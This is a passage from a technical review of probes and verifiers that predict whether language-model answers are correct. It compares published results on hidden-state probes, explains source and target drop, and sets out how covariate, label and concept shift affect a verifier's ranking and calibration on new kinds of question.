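A language model processes text from left to right, so the hidden state at each token reflects only the text up to that point. A probe at the end of the question runs before the model has written anything, so, like P(IK), it gives every answer to that question the same score. A probe at the last token of the answer can use the whole answer, but by then the model may be writing about something else. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) give the example of an answer that names Hartford as the capital of Connecticut and then describes the city. Only "Hartford"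 determines whether the answer is correct, so they read the hidden state there.

The experiments used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and ten datasets, most with 10,000 training and 10,000 test questions. The probes were logistic regressions with default settings. The table gives AUROC for two of the models on trivia, mathematical problems, and Winobias, which asks which of two people a pronoun refers to.

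| Score | Mistral 7B: trivia | Winobias | Math | Llama 3 8B: trivia | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the key words (untrained) | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Probe at end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe at last token of answer | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe at key words | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

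The probe at the key words did best in every column. Its advantage over the untrained score was very large on Winobias but only 0.04 for Llama on trivia. For Mistral on trivia, the probe at the end of the question did better than the one at the end of the answer. Much of what the later probe detected may therefore have been the difficulty of the question.

To find the key words in an answer, Orgad and colleagues searched the text for the reference answer. When it was missing, they asked a language model to extract the words that answered the question. There is no reference answer in live use, so the operator has to rely on extraction every time. In a trial on 1,000 trivia answers, the four models extracted the key words from their own answers 95% to 99% of the time. Using different methods for right and wrong answers might also have given the probes a small clue about which answers were right.

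The probe at the key words can distinguish between answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and returned the one the probe scored highest, which improved accuracy on all three tasks. The gains reached 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions, such as those that the model usually got wrong but occasionally got right. The gains were small on trivia questions that the model usually got right.

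Other probes were trained to predict the kind of error a model makes. Their AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for recognising questions on which the model gave many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which it kept repeating the same wrong answer. Sampling methods miss repeated mistakes too, so a probe may help less than hoped where those methods are weakest.

### True and false statements

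Much of the interest in probes comes from *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), which used statements instead of questions. Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of the false ones by swapping entries in a table, for instance giving hydrogen the atomic number of another element. They ran the statements through two language models, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, and trained a small neural network, with three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, to classify each statement as true or false from the hidden state at the end of the statement.

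Azaria and Mitchell trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, to check that it had not just learned facts about one topic. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama 2, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy for Llama 2 ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. The same kind of network did little better than guessing when it used text representations from BERT, which suggests that the wording alone did not reveal the answers.

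Probes were less accurate on sentences that the model itself produced, which are what a verifier has to judge. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT write 245 factual sentences, which three people checked. The best probe classified 64% of them correctly, or 71% after the researchers used some of the sentences to choose a better threshold. GPT-4 classified 84% correctly when asked whether each sentence was true. The model's own errors may be harder to detect because they are statements to which it assigned a high probability, whereas many of the false statements made by swapping table entries were absurd.

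Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and added negated statements. A probe that detects truth should classify "The earth orbits the sun" as true and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as false. About half of the negated statements were true. The table shows probe accuracy at three layers, counted from the end of the model.

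| Test statements | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts, after extra training | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Companies | 72.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Negated companies | 55.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Negated companies, after extra training | 56.7% | 62.9% | 59.6% |

Five of the six probes trained only on affirmative statements did worse than guessing on the negated ones. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 17% on the negated facts, since it would be right only on those whose affirmative versions it had gotten wrong. The real probes were somewhere between ignoring "not" and tracking the truth. The extra training helped only modestly, even though it included the affirmative versions of the test statements and several hundred negated statements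 about the other topic.

Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that the probes had learned some property that coincides with truth in the training data, such as being true and containing no negation. They add that more varied data can't remove every such property, because researchers can only train on statements whose truth they are sure of. For example, a probe might learn to recognise statements that are both true and easy to verify, and no test on easily verified statements would reveal this.

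They had no more success with Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that needs no labels. It trains a probe to give a statement and its negation scores that add up to 1 and are far from 0.5. Accuracy was between 50% and 57%. In the last layer, the average score was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, so the probe had mostly learned to detect negation.

Later work suggests that probes can overcome the negation problem. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), written in response to it, reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that probes handled negation better on more capable models. But both papers mainly concern statements that the model didn't write, and a probe that handles "not" correctly may still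 fail on a new kind of question.

### From one dataset to another

Orgad and colleagues tested transfer between all ten of their datasets. For each test dataset, they found the best layer and token, then trained probes at that position on each of the other nine. This favours the probes, because a developer without graded answers from the new source couldn't choose the position this way. They also reversed any ranking that was worse than chance, so an AUROC of 0.4 counted as 0.6.

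Even so, transfer was weak. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, which earlier researchers had taken as evidence of a general signal of truth, but the probes rarely did better than the lowest token probability in the key words, a score that needs no training. When they did, it was mostly between datasets that call for similar skills. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions, and among three sets that test common-sense reasoning. Transfer between trivia and mathematics worked better in one direction than the other, which Orgad and colleagues could not explain.

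They concluded that language models have many skill-specific signals of truthfulness rather than a universal one. There is strong evidence that a developer who trains a probe on one task and uses it on a very different one will probably gain nothing over token probabilities. It is harder to establish that models lack a universal signal. One could exist and overlap with token probabilities, or a probe trained on a single dataset could miss it because some cue peculiar to that dataset predicts the labels better.

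In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) tried to keep probes from relying on an answer's length or style. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a probe, a small network, to predict whether that word was the right verdict. Each answer's length and style occur equally often with right and wrong verdicts, so neither can predict the verdict's correctness by itself. They trained on TriviaQA and tested on two other sets of factual questions, using three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The new probes beat ordinary ones in five of six tests, with an average AUROC of 0.67 against 0.62. On TriviaQA, the ordinary probes were better for two of the three models.

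This gain is modest, and its cause is uncertain. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of probe read different tokens. The labels also don't rule out shortcuts. If short answers are more often correct, a network can learn that "True" fits short answers and "False" fits long ones. The main comparisons are with other probes rather than token probabilities, and all three datasets test factual recall, where Orgad and colleagues had also found transfer.

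Transfer also varies with the primary system. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports results for probes moved between three datasets without retraining. The probes for Llama kept 81% of their advantage in accuracy over always guessing the more common label, while those for Gemma and Qwen did worse on average than that guess. In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) found a milder loss of 0.05 to 0.07 in AUROC for a small Gemma 3 model.

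### New systems and new questions

Recent experiments have tested the effects of changing the primary system and changing the questions separately. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers. The probe scores each token as the model writes it, so it can flag one false detail in an otherwise accurate answer. Claude 4 Sonnet supplied the training labels by looking up each entity on the web. A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50.

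An invented date such as "born in 2002" may be wrong only in its last two digits, so a loss that treats every token in the phrase as false gives the probe some misleading targets. Obeso and colleagues used a loss with two parts,

L = (1 − ω)·Σ αᵢ·ℓ(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω·Σ ℓ(yₛ, max pᵢ),

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss and a label of 1 now means "invented". The first sum runs over all tokens, with αᵢ giving those inside entities ten times the weight of the rest. The second runs over entities and uses only the highest-scoring token in each. One high-scoring token is enough to flag an invented entity, but every token in a genuine one has to score low. During training ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe starts with a target for every token and later concentrates on the most informative ones.

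On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.867 and a version with low-rank adapters had 0.905, compared with 0.714 for the best untrained score. With adapters, the probe detected only about 70% of invented entities at a threshold that also flagged 10% of genuine ones. It also isn't designed to detect false relations between real people or places.

To test transfer between systems, Obeso and colleagues trained a probe with adapters on each of five models, then ran each model with its probe on text written by the other four. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the figure for the model's own text. This agrees with Xiao and colleagues' finding, for fine-tuned verifiers, that one model can detect another's errors from the text. Larger models were better detectors, and text from larger models was harder to check.

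Linear probes transferred better from long answers to short trivia answers than the other way around. When tested on long answers, probes trained on trivia scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on trivia.

The main probes, trained on a mixture of long answers and trivia, also did well on mathematics problems, which contain no entities to invent. For the 70B model, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.864, compared with 0.793 for the best score that required no training. For Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe reached 0.845, slightly below semantic entropy's 0.852, while the probe with adapters reached 0.885. This is one of the better examples of a probe working on a very different task, but length may explain part of the result, because each solution's score was the highest among its tokens, which tends to be higher for longer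 solutions.

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, tested both kinds of transfer and got very different results. Their method inserts a few trainable vectors into the model's input, as if they were extra words, and trains them together with the probe while the model's own weights stay fixed. With M vectors of d numbers each, there are M·d + d + 1 numbers to train, or 24,577 for five vectors of length 4,096. Training takes longer than for an ordinary probe because every step requires running the whole model. It took about 85 GPU-minutes for trivia with an 8-billion-parameter model, and 27 hours for grade-school mathematics with a 32-billion-parameter one.

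When the training and test questions came from the same source, the extra vectors improved AUROC in eight of nine model-dataset combinations. For Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.868. Detectors also worked on other systems' trivia answers. Each detector generally did best on its own model's answers, but the best detector for a given system's answers was usually the largest one, even when it came from a different model.

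Mrykhin and Malykh then trained on two datasets and tested on the third, using Gemma 3 12B. The table shows these results alongside those for Qwen3-8B with training and test questions from the same dataset. MedQA consists of multiple-choice medical questions.

| Test dataset | Same dataset (Qwen3-8B), linear probe | Same dataset, with prompt vectors | Held-out dataset (Gemma 3 12B), linear probe | Held-out dataset, with prompt vectors |
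|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.762 | 0.856 | 0.549 | 0.625 |
| GSM8K | 0.776 | 0.839 | 0.568 | 0.516 |
| MedQA | 0.700 | 0.734 | 0.512 | 0.527 |

Most of the results on held-out datasets are close to guessing, though the table doesn't measure the exact drop in performance because the models differ. The test is severe because the three datasets differ in both subject and format. One has short answers, another has worked solutions, and the third is multiple choice.

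Rathmayr and colleagues built probes that use the hidden states of a separate model, which they call the observer, instead of those of the system that wrote the answer. The observer reads the source documents, the question and the finished answer, and the probes take the average of its hidden states over the answer as input. The probes can therefore check commercial systems whose weights are secret. Their labels record whether the documents support the answer, which is different from whether it is correct, because an answer can faithfully repeat a mistake in its source.

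Rathmayr and colleagues trained their probes on RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and other texts from six systems. With four different observer models, the probes' AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894. Asking the same models directly whether the text contained anything unsupported gave an AUROC of only 0.418 to 0.728, although the researchers tried just one prompt. Pooling the six systems somewhat inflates the probes' scores because some systems made unsupported claims far more often than others. For the best observer, AUROC within each system averaged 0.857, compared with 0.894 for all six together.

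Rathmayr and colleagues found that leaving one system out of the training data reduced performance only slightly, by no more than about 0.02. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) supports using a separate model. In its tests, a small observer model located the start of a hallucination in Mistral's text at least as well as a detector that used Mistral's own hidden states.

The observer probes transferred less well to new material than to new systems. On HaluEval, a benchmark they had not been trained on, AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 for dialogue, and 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which may explain the weaker dialogue results. It does contain summaries, including 900 in its test set, but the probes' AUROC on summaries was still 0.10 to 0.17 lower on HaluEval than on RAGTruth.

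## Testing a verifier on new kinds of question

Similar probes score from about 0.5 to more than 0.85 AUROC on material unlike their training data. Differences between the probes and between the tests both contribute to this spread. To measure how well a verifier transfers, a developer has to choose what to compare it with, and the most obvious comparison can be misleading.

### Source drop and target drop

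The obvious comparison is with the verifier's own score on familiar questions. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, call that difference the source drop and argue for a second measure, the target drop. Let SS be the score of a verifier trained and tested on the source, ST the score of the same verifier on the target, meaning the new kind of question, and TT the score of a verifier trained and tested on the target. Then

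source drop = SS − ST,

target drop = TT − ST,

and so

source drop = target drop + (SS − TT).

The term in brackets measures how much easier the primary system's errors are to predict on the source than on the target, and is unrelated to transfer. The figures below are invented AUROCs for a verifier trained on trivia.

| Target | SS | ST | TT | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
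| Tax law | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Cookery | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Arithmetic | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.97 | −0.02 | 0.09 |

The source drop is the same for tax law and cookery. On tax law, even a verifier trained on tax questions reaches only 0.73, and the trivia verifier does almost as well. On cookery, training on the new questions would recover nearly the whole loss. The source drop is misleading in the opposite direction in the arithmetic row, where the trivia verifier seems to improve on the new questions but scores well below what training on them would achieve.

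Calderon and colleagues measured the source drop and the target drop for 21 language models on seven tasks, across more than 14,000 pairs of source and target. None of the tasks was answer verification, but both drops are calculated the same way for verifiers. For models fine-tuned to answer questions, the difference in difficulty between source and target explained about 75% of the variation in the source drop and 14% of the variation in the target drop. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a large source drop often means only that the target is harder, and prefer the target drop when a study can report just one.

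Jafar and colleagues applied both measures to probes that predict errors before the model answers. They trained a probe on each of nine medical question sets and tested it on the other eight, which gives 72 transfers. The two drops have the same average, 0.066 in AUROC, because each set is the source and the target equally often. The probe trained on the target set did better than the transferred probe in 49 of the 72 cases. Among five reading-comprehension sets, the average drop was 0.051, and the target-trained probe did better in 15 of 20 cases. Probes transferred far worse between the two groups, with an average AUROC of 0.50 from medical sets to reading comprehension and 0.49 in the other direction.

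The reference probe, which is trained on the target set, can be unreliable. On iCliniq, a set of online medical consultations, it had an AUROC of 0.479, while a probe trained on the other eight sets reached 0.833. The primary system made only 8 errors in the 130 test answers. If its error rate was the same on the 325 training answers, the reference probe had about 20 errors to learn from.

### A test procedure

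A test of transfer can follow these steps:

1. Set aside a fixed set of graded answers from the target, and remove training questions that nearly duplicate them.
2. Train a verifier on other graded answers from the target, as the reference.
3. Train the same design on sources less and less like the target, always with the same number of graded answers.
4. Score the same test answers with a strong untrained confidence score, and with a simple classifier that sees only the text.
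5. Report ranking and calibration for each, separately for every target.
6. Repeat with several targets and several random seeds.

The test answers stay fixed while the training data change, so every comparison with the reference is a target drop. The training sets also need to be the same size. If one verifier learned from 10,000 trivia answers and another from 1,000 legal ones, the difference between their scores on legal questions would reflect both the amount of training data and its source.

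Duplicates are easy to miss when datasets share an origin. Jafar and colleagues found 29 near-duplicate pairs between two medical sets that both draw on the US medical licensing examination. Some pairs matched a training question in one set with a test question in the other. When the team reran the test with both sets held out together, the results hardly changed.

A developer learns more from step 3 when each shift changes one thing. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) used 500 medical examination questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. A language model rewrote every question-answer pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinician's shorthand and internet slang. Linear probes on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters judged whether the supplied answer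 was right. The probes were trained on the textbook style, and their AUROC averaged 0.775 on unseen questions in that style.

| What changed | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Dataset: medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| Dataset: MedMCQA, from Indian entrance examinations | 0.21 |

Testing only on MedMCQA would have made the probes appear to fail on new medical questions in general, while testing only on new specialties would have made them appear to transfer almost perfectly. The figure for style ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 depending on how the researchers chose the layer, so a change of style may reduce performance as much as the move to MMLU does. The figures for new datasets are source drops, which include any difference in how hard the errors are to detect.

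A transferred verifier has to beat the untrained score from step 4, which is much harder than beating chance. Bhandari and colleagues report that their trivia-trained probes transferred significantly (p ≤ 0.001) to another set of factual questions, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.68 across the three models. But with a large enough test set, even a nearly useless verifier has an AUROC significantly different from 0.5, which is chance.

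*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026) compares an untrained score with classifiers trained on the target dataset and on a different dataset, all using the same signal. The signal is how widely each of a model's attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, spreads its weight over the text. The plain average over all heads, which needs no training, had a mean AUROC of 0.736 across five models and five datasets. A logistic regression fitted to the same numbers added 0.141 when trained on the target dataset, but differed from the plain average by 0.001 when trained on another dataset. Without the plain average for comparison, an AUROC in the low 0.70s on unfamiliar questions would look like successful transfer.

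The text-only classifier is useful because the wording of some benchmarks gives the labels away. *PARALLAX* (2026) argues that a probe that does no better than such a classifier has only detected phrasing. On the medical sets of Jafar and colleagues, a word-count model had an AUROC of 0.582, compared with 0.627 for the probe trained on the other eight sets. The 95% interval for the difference was −0.023 to 0.109, so the hidden states may have added nothing. The gap was larger on reading comprehension, where the word-count model scored 0.547 and the probe 0.763.

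Transfer tests should report calibration separately, because ranking measures such as AUROC don't show when it gets worse. The probes of Mishra and colleagues had an average calibration error of 0.341 over the four models and four styles, and Platt scaling lowered this to 0.135. Each measurement used about 100 answers, so even a perfectly calibrated probe could show an error of around 0.1 by chance. The best cut-off between right and wrong answers, a cruder measure, ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across styles for one model. Rathmayr and colleagues report only AUROC for their transfer tests, and warn that the default threshold is further off on new data than on familiar data.

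Step 5 uses separate figures because pooling groups of test answers with different error rates inflates AUROC. Rathmayr and colleagues found this when pooling tasks as well as when pooling primary systems. Their best detector had an AUROC of 0.924 on all tasks together, but an average of 0.901 when each task was scored separately.

### Five degrees of shift

The largest test of this kind is ProbeDrift, which Stacey and colleagues built and used to train more than 2,000 probes. The main results cover two primary systems, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on six test sets. SciQ (school science), TriviaQA and CoQA have short answers, averaging two words. The other three sets have outputs averaging 37 words, and only one of them, PubMedQA (biomedical), is question answering. The other two, XSum and CNN/DailyMail, are news summarisation.

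Each probe learned from 1,800 answers. For the test on TriviaQA, these came in turn from

- TriviaQA itself;
- nine other datasets, 200 answers each, covering both questions and summaries;
- MedQuAD, a single set of medical questions;
- three summarisation datasets, 600 answers each;
- SamSum, a single set of dialogues to summarise.

The summarisation tests reverse the roles of the two tasks. The table gives PRR for Azaria and Mitchell's network, which takes the hidden state averaged over the answer as input, and for the maximum-probability score. AlignScore graded the answers.

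| Score | Own source | Nine others | One, same task | Several, different task | One, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, short answers: middle-layer probe | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Last-layer probe | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Maximum probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, short answers: middle-layer probe | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
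| Maximum probability | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Llama, long answers: middle-layer probe | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Maximum probability | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Gemma, long answers: middle-layer probe | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| Maximum probability | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

On short answers, the middle-layer probe trained on target data beat the maximum-probability score by only 0.06 in PRR for Llama, and did worse than it for Gemma. Every shift lowered the probe's PRR by at least 0.17. These drops are relative to a probe trained on target data and tested on the same questions, so harder test questions cannot explain them. Stacey and colleagues also tested newer designs that read attention patterns or measure how far a hidden state lies from the training data. On short answers, only two methods beat the maximum-probability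 score after a shift, and both incorporate that score. For Llama with nine training sets, they scored 0.59 and 0.61, compared with 0.57 for maximum probability alone.

The scores don't fall steadily from left to right. Llama's middle-layer probe did worse after training on MedQuAD, the only other question-answering set in the test, than after training on summaries. MedQuAD is entirely medical, so it differs from trivia even though the task is the same.

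Chance also affects the main results, because they come from one training run per probe. Stacey and colleagues repeated some of them with five random seeds. When the middle-layer probe was trained on summaries and tested on SciQ, its PRR had a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs. The last-layer probe had a PRR of −0.33 in the original run, but the mean of five runs was −0.02. Using that mean would raise its three-dataset average in the table from −0.14 to about −0.04. The general decline also appeared in the repeated runs, but the order of neighbouring columns and the size of the negative scores are not very reliable.

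On long answers, however, nearly every method was close to chance outside the training distribution, and so was the maximum-probability score. Stacey and colleagues tried eight other untrained scores, and the best averaged 0.10 for Llama and 0.07 for Gemma. An operator with long answers therefore has no good untrained score to use. A probe trained on the target scored 0.32 and was clearly the most useful option in the test.

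The grader may explain part of this failure. With GPT-5 as the grader, the same Llama probes had an average PRR on long answers of 0.33 on the training source and 0.08 to 0.14 elsewhere, which is weak but better than with AlignScore. On PubMedQA alone, the probe trained on dialogue summaries scored 0.37, about the same as the probe trained on PubMedQA (0.36). To check the graders, one of the researchers compared 50 pairs of answers per dataset. On XSum, AlignScore's agreement with that person's preferences was 0.32 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.56), where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a near-zero PRR measured against such labels is weak evidence about the probe.

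### Choices that matter only under shift

Several design choices that seem to matter little on familiar questions strongly affect transfer. Stacey and colleagues compared them on SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA, using six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters for the main checks. Reading the last layer instead of the middle one lowered the average PRR from 0.59 to 0.55 with training data from the target task, and from 0.20 to 0.05 with data from a different task. Layers near the middle did about as well as the middle one, except in a small Qwen model, which did best with later layers.

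The choice of which answer tokens the probe reads had a similar effect. Averaging the hidden states over all the answer's tokens gave a PRR of 0.59 on the training source, and using only the last token gave 0.57. With training data from a different task, the PRRs were 0.20 and 0.08. In the intermediate case, with nine varied training sets, the two methods did equally well. These results are compatible with the advantage that Orgad and colleagues found for reading the key words, because an average over a two-word answer covers little besides the key words.

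The effect of the grader used for the training labels is harder to assess. On short answers from Llama, with AlignScore grading the test, probes trained on AlignScore's labels did slightly better than those trained on a language model's labels when tested on the source they were trained on (0.69 against 0.66), and slightly worse when trained on nine other datasets (0.52 against 0.56). Both differences are within the variation between seeds. The effect was much larger on PubMedQA. With a language model grading the test, training on its labels instead of AlignScore's raised PRR from 0.36 to 0.69 on the training source and from 0.06 to 0.46 after training on a different task, but made no difference after training on nine other datasets.

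Other choices mattered less. Larger and more elaborate networks transferred about as well as the simple one, and so did a linear probe trained by gradient descent. Linear probes fitted by solving the equations directly did worse. Quadrupling the training data raised Llama's PRR only from 0.36 to 0.40 with nine other training sets, and from 0.30 to 0.32 with a different task. Scores on held-out answers from the training source would give a developer little reason to prefer the middle layer or averaging across tokens, so those choices need a validation set from a source the probe has not seen.

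ProbeDrift's findings are limited to primary systems with fewer than 10 billion parameters and to ranking, so they provide no evidence on calibration. Its shifts also change several things at once. Moving from TriviaQA to CNN/DailyMail changes the subject, the task and the difficulty, and lengthens the average answer from 2 words to 54. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge this and average over datasets to reduce the influence of any one of them, but averaging can't identify which change reduced performance. Mishra and colleagues can identify this because they make one change at a time, though so far they have tested only medical examination questions and similarly small models.

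### Why papers disagree about transfer

Stacey and colleagues also reviewed 16 papers on probes and related methods from 2024 onwards. Thirteen tested on new data, and no two used the same combination of datasets. They report that 54% tested only one type of shift, but their own list of papers shows six of the 13, or 46%. They also found that 46% left out a strong untrained score based on token probabilities, and 61% left out a probe on middle-layer hidden states.

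Seven of the 13 papers reported that their method beat every baseline on new data, but by this count none of the seven included both the strong untrained score and the middle-layer probe. The one paper that included both did not report beating every baseline. The seven may still be right, but their comparisons don't show whether the method transferred well or the baselines were weak.

Studies can also reach conflicting results when one of them uses a verifier for a task it was not built for. Obeso and colleagues reported that their detector of invented names and dates transferred well. In ProbeDrift, the version of that detector for Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.38 on short answers and −0.02 on long ones, although it was trained on over five times as much data as the other probes. But Stacey and colleagues had it score each answer as if it were a single name or date, whereas Obeso and colleagues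 had trained it to find false details inside longer texts.

Belikova and Rykov (2026) generalise this point in *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers evaluate hallucination detectors. They treat a score as a property of a detector and a benchmark together, and describe benchmarks by three features: where the errors come from, which kinds of error the labels distinguish, and whether the labels apply to a whole answer, a single claim or a stretch of words. A model may make errors unprompted, or researchers may provoke them, for instance by withholding a document the model needs, or insert them directly. The origin of the errors can matter a good deal. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's probes did worse on a model's own sentences than on statements made false by swapping table entries.

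Belikova and Rykov measured how much the scoring rule alone can change a score, using 154 texts in which several people had marked the hallucinated words. They treated one person's marks as the prediction and scored them against everyone else's. Changing the reference from the words most of the others had marked to the words any of them had marked lowered the score for the same predictions from 0.29 to 0.07 on a measure that requires identical boundaries. It raised the score from 0.41 to 0.75 on a measure that accepts any prediction inside a marked region. However, Belikova and Rykov show that the second measure also gives a perfect score to a detector that marks a single character in every region.

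They conclude that scores from two benchmarks are directly comparable only if the labels mean the same thing and apply to the same unit of text, the metric is the same, and the answers are sufficiently alike. Few pairs of published transfer results meet those conditions. *OpenHalDet* (2026) addresses this by testing detectors on the same generated answers, with the same labels and the same training and test split.

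## Why verifiers fail on new kinds of question

Let x be the features a verifier can observe, such as the wording of an answer or the hidden states behind it, and let y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The verifier estimates P(y = 1 | x) from its training data. New questions can differ from that data in three ways, each of which harms the verifier differently: x may have a different distribution, the overall share of correct answers may differ, or the same x may go with a different chance of being correct.

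### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians call a change in the inputs alone covariate shift:

P_new(x) ≠ P_old(x), while P_new(y | x) = P_old(y | x).

Suppose the primary system gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, and the verifier has learned to score them 0.9 and 0.5. Easy questions make up 80% of the training data but only 20% of what users ask. The scores are still accurate for both kinds of question. If the system shows only answers that score above 0.8, 90% of them are still correct, but coverage falls from 80% to 20%. AUROC also falls, from 0.72 to 0.63, because most pairs of a right and a wrong answer now come from two hard questions, which have the same score. In practice, a verifier may also receive inputs unlike anything in its training data, and its scores for those inputs are unreliable.

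Label shift is a change in the share of correct answers, while right answers still look like the old right answers and wrong ones like the old wrong ones:

P_new(y) ≠ P_old(y), while P_new(x | y) = P_old(x | y).

AUROC stays the same because it compares right answers with wrong ones regardless of how many there are of each. The probabilities become wrong, but one correction repairs them. If π is the share of correct answers,

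new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)].

If the share of correct answers falls from 80% to 40%, the odds that any given answer is right shrink by a factor of six, and a score of 0.9 now means a 60% chance of being right. An operator who wants every answer shown to have at least an 80% chance of being right has to raise the score threshold from 0.80 to 0.96.

In concept shift, the relation between features and correctness changes:

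P_new(y | x) ≠ P_old(y | x).

In a hypothetical example, a verifier's only input is whether an answer is short or long, and there are equal numbers of each. In training, 80% of short answers and 40% of long ones are correct. On the new source, these figures are reversed. AUROC drops from 0.71 to 0.29, and with a threshold that shows only short answers, the share of shown answers that are correct falls from 80% to 40%.

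In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2-7B right and wrong answers and measured P(True), the probability the model assigns to an answer being true. Its AUROC was 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary datasets. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it was 0.48 in one comparison and 0.64 in another. The model gave the misconceptions high probabilities, so a high P(True) was no longer a good sign of a right answer.

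| | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Order stays right, though AUROC can move | AUROC unchanged | Can fail or reverse |
| Calibration | Survives on inputs that the training data covered | Fails, but one correction to the odds repairs it | Can fail, with no general repair |
| Fixed threshold | Shown answers still meet it on average, but coverage changes | Accuracy of shown answers changes | No guarantee |
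| Detectable without labels | Yes, from the inputs | Usually, from the scores | No, if the inputs look the same |

An operator can detect covariate shift by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Under label shift, the operator can also estimate π, the new share of correct answers, from unlabeled scores. If 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones pass some threshold, the share of all answers that pass is q = 0.8π + 0.3(1 − π), so π = (q − 0.3)/0.5. If q falls from 70% to 50%, the share of correct answers has fallen from 80% to 40%. But the formula holds only for pure label shift. In the example with easy and hard questions, it gives a negative share.

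Concept shift can go undetected. In the example with short and long answers, the inputs, the scores and the overall accuracy of 60% are the same before and after the shift, so only graded answers from the new source would reveal the reversal.

The kind of shift also depends on which features the verifier has. Kamath and colleagues found that when BERT gave answers the same probability, those on SQuAD were right much more often than those on other datasets. For a verifier that has only this probability, moving from SQuAD to the other datasets is a concept shift. If the verifier also has a feature that identifies the dataset, and has trained on both SQuAD and the others, the move is only a covariate shift. More features can make a verifier more stable, but they also give it more ways to pick up accidental patterns.

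### Separate signals for separate tasks

Probes may fail on new kinds of question because language models have a different internal signal of correctness for each task. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) argues for this explanation in detail. They trained linear probes on seven datasets: general factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD), biology (BioASQ), and mathematical word problems (SVAMP and GSM8K). The main results come from the last layer of Qwen2.5 7B, at the token that ends the answer.

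They compared the probes' weight vectors by cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖·‖v‖),

which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs of probes were below 0.5. TriviaQA and Natural Questions were above 0.7, and probes did transfer among the three sets of general factual questions. Across all pairs, similarity had a correlation of 0.59 with how close a transferred probe came to one trained on the target. That accounts for about 35% of the variation in transfer.

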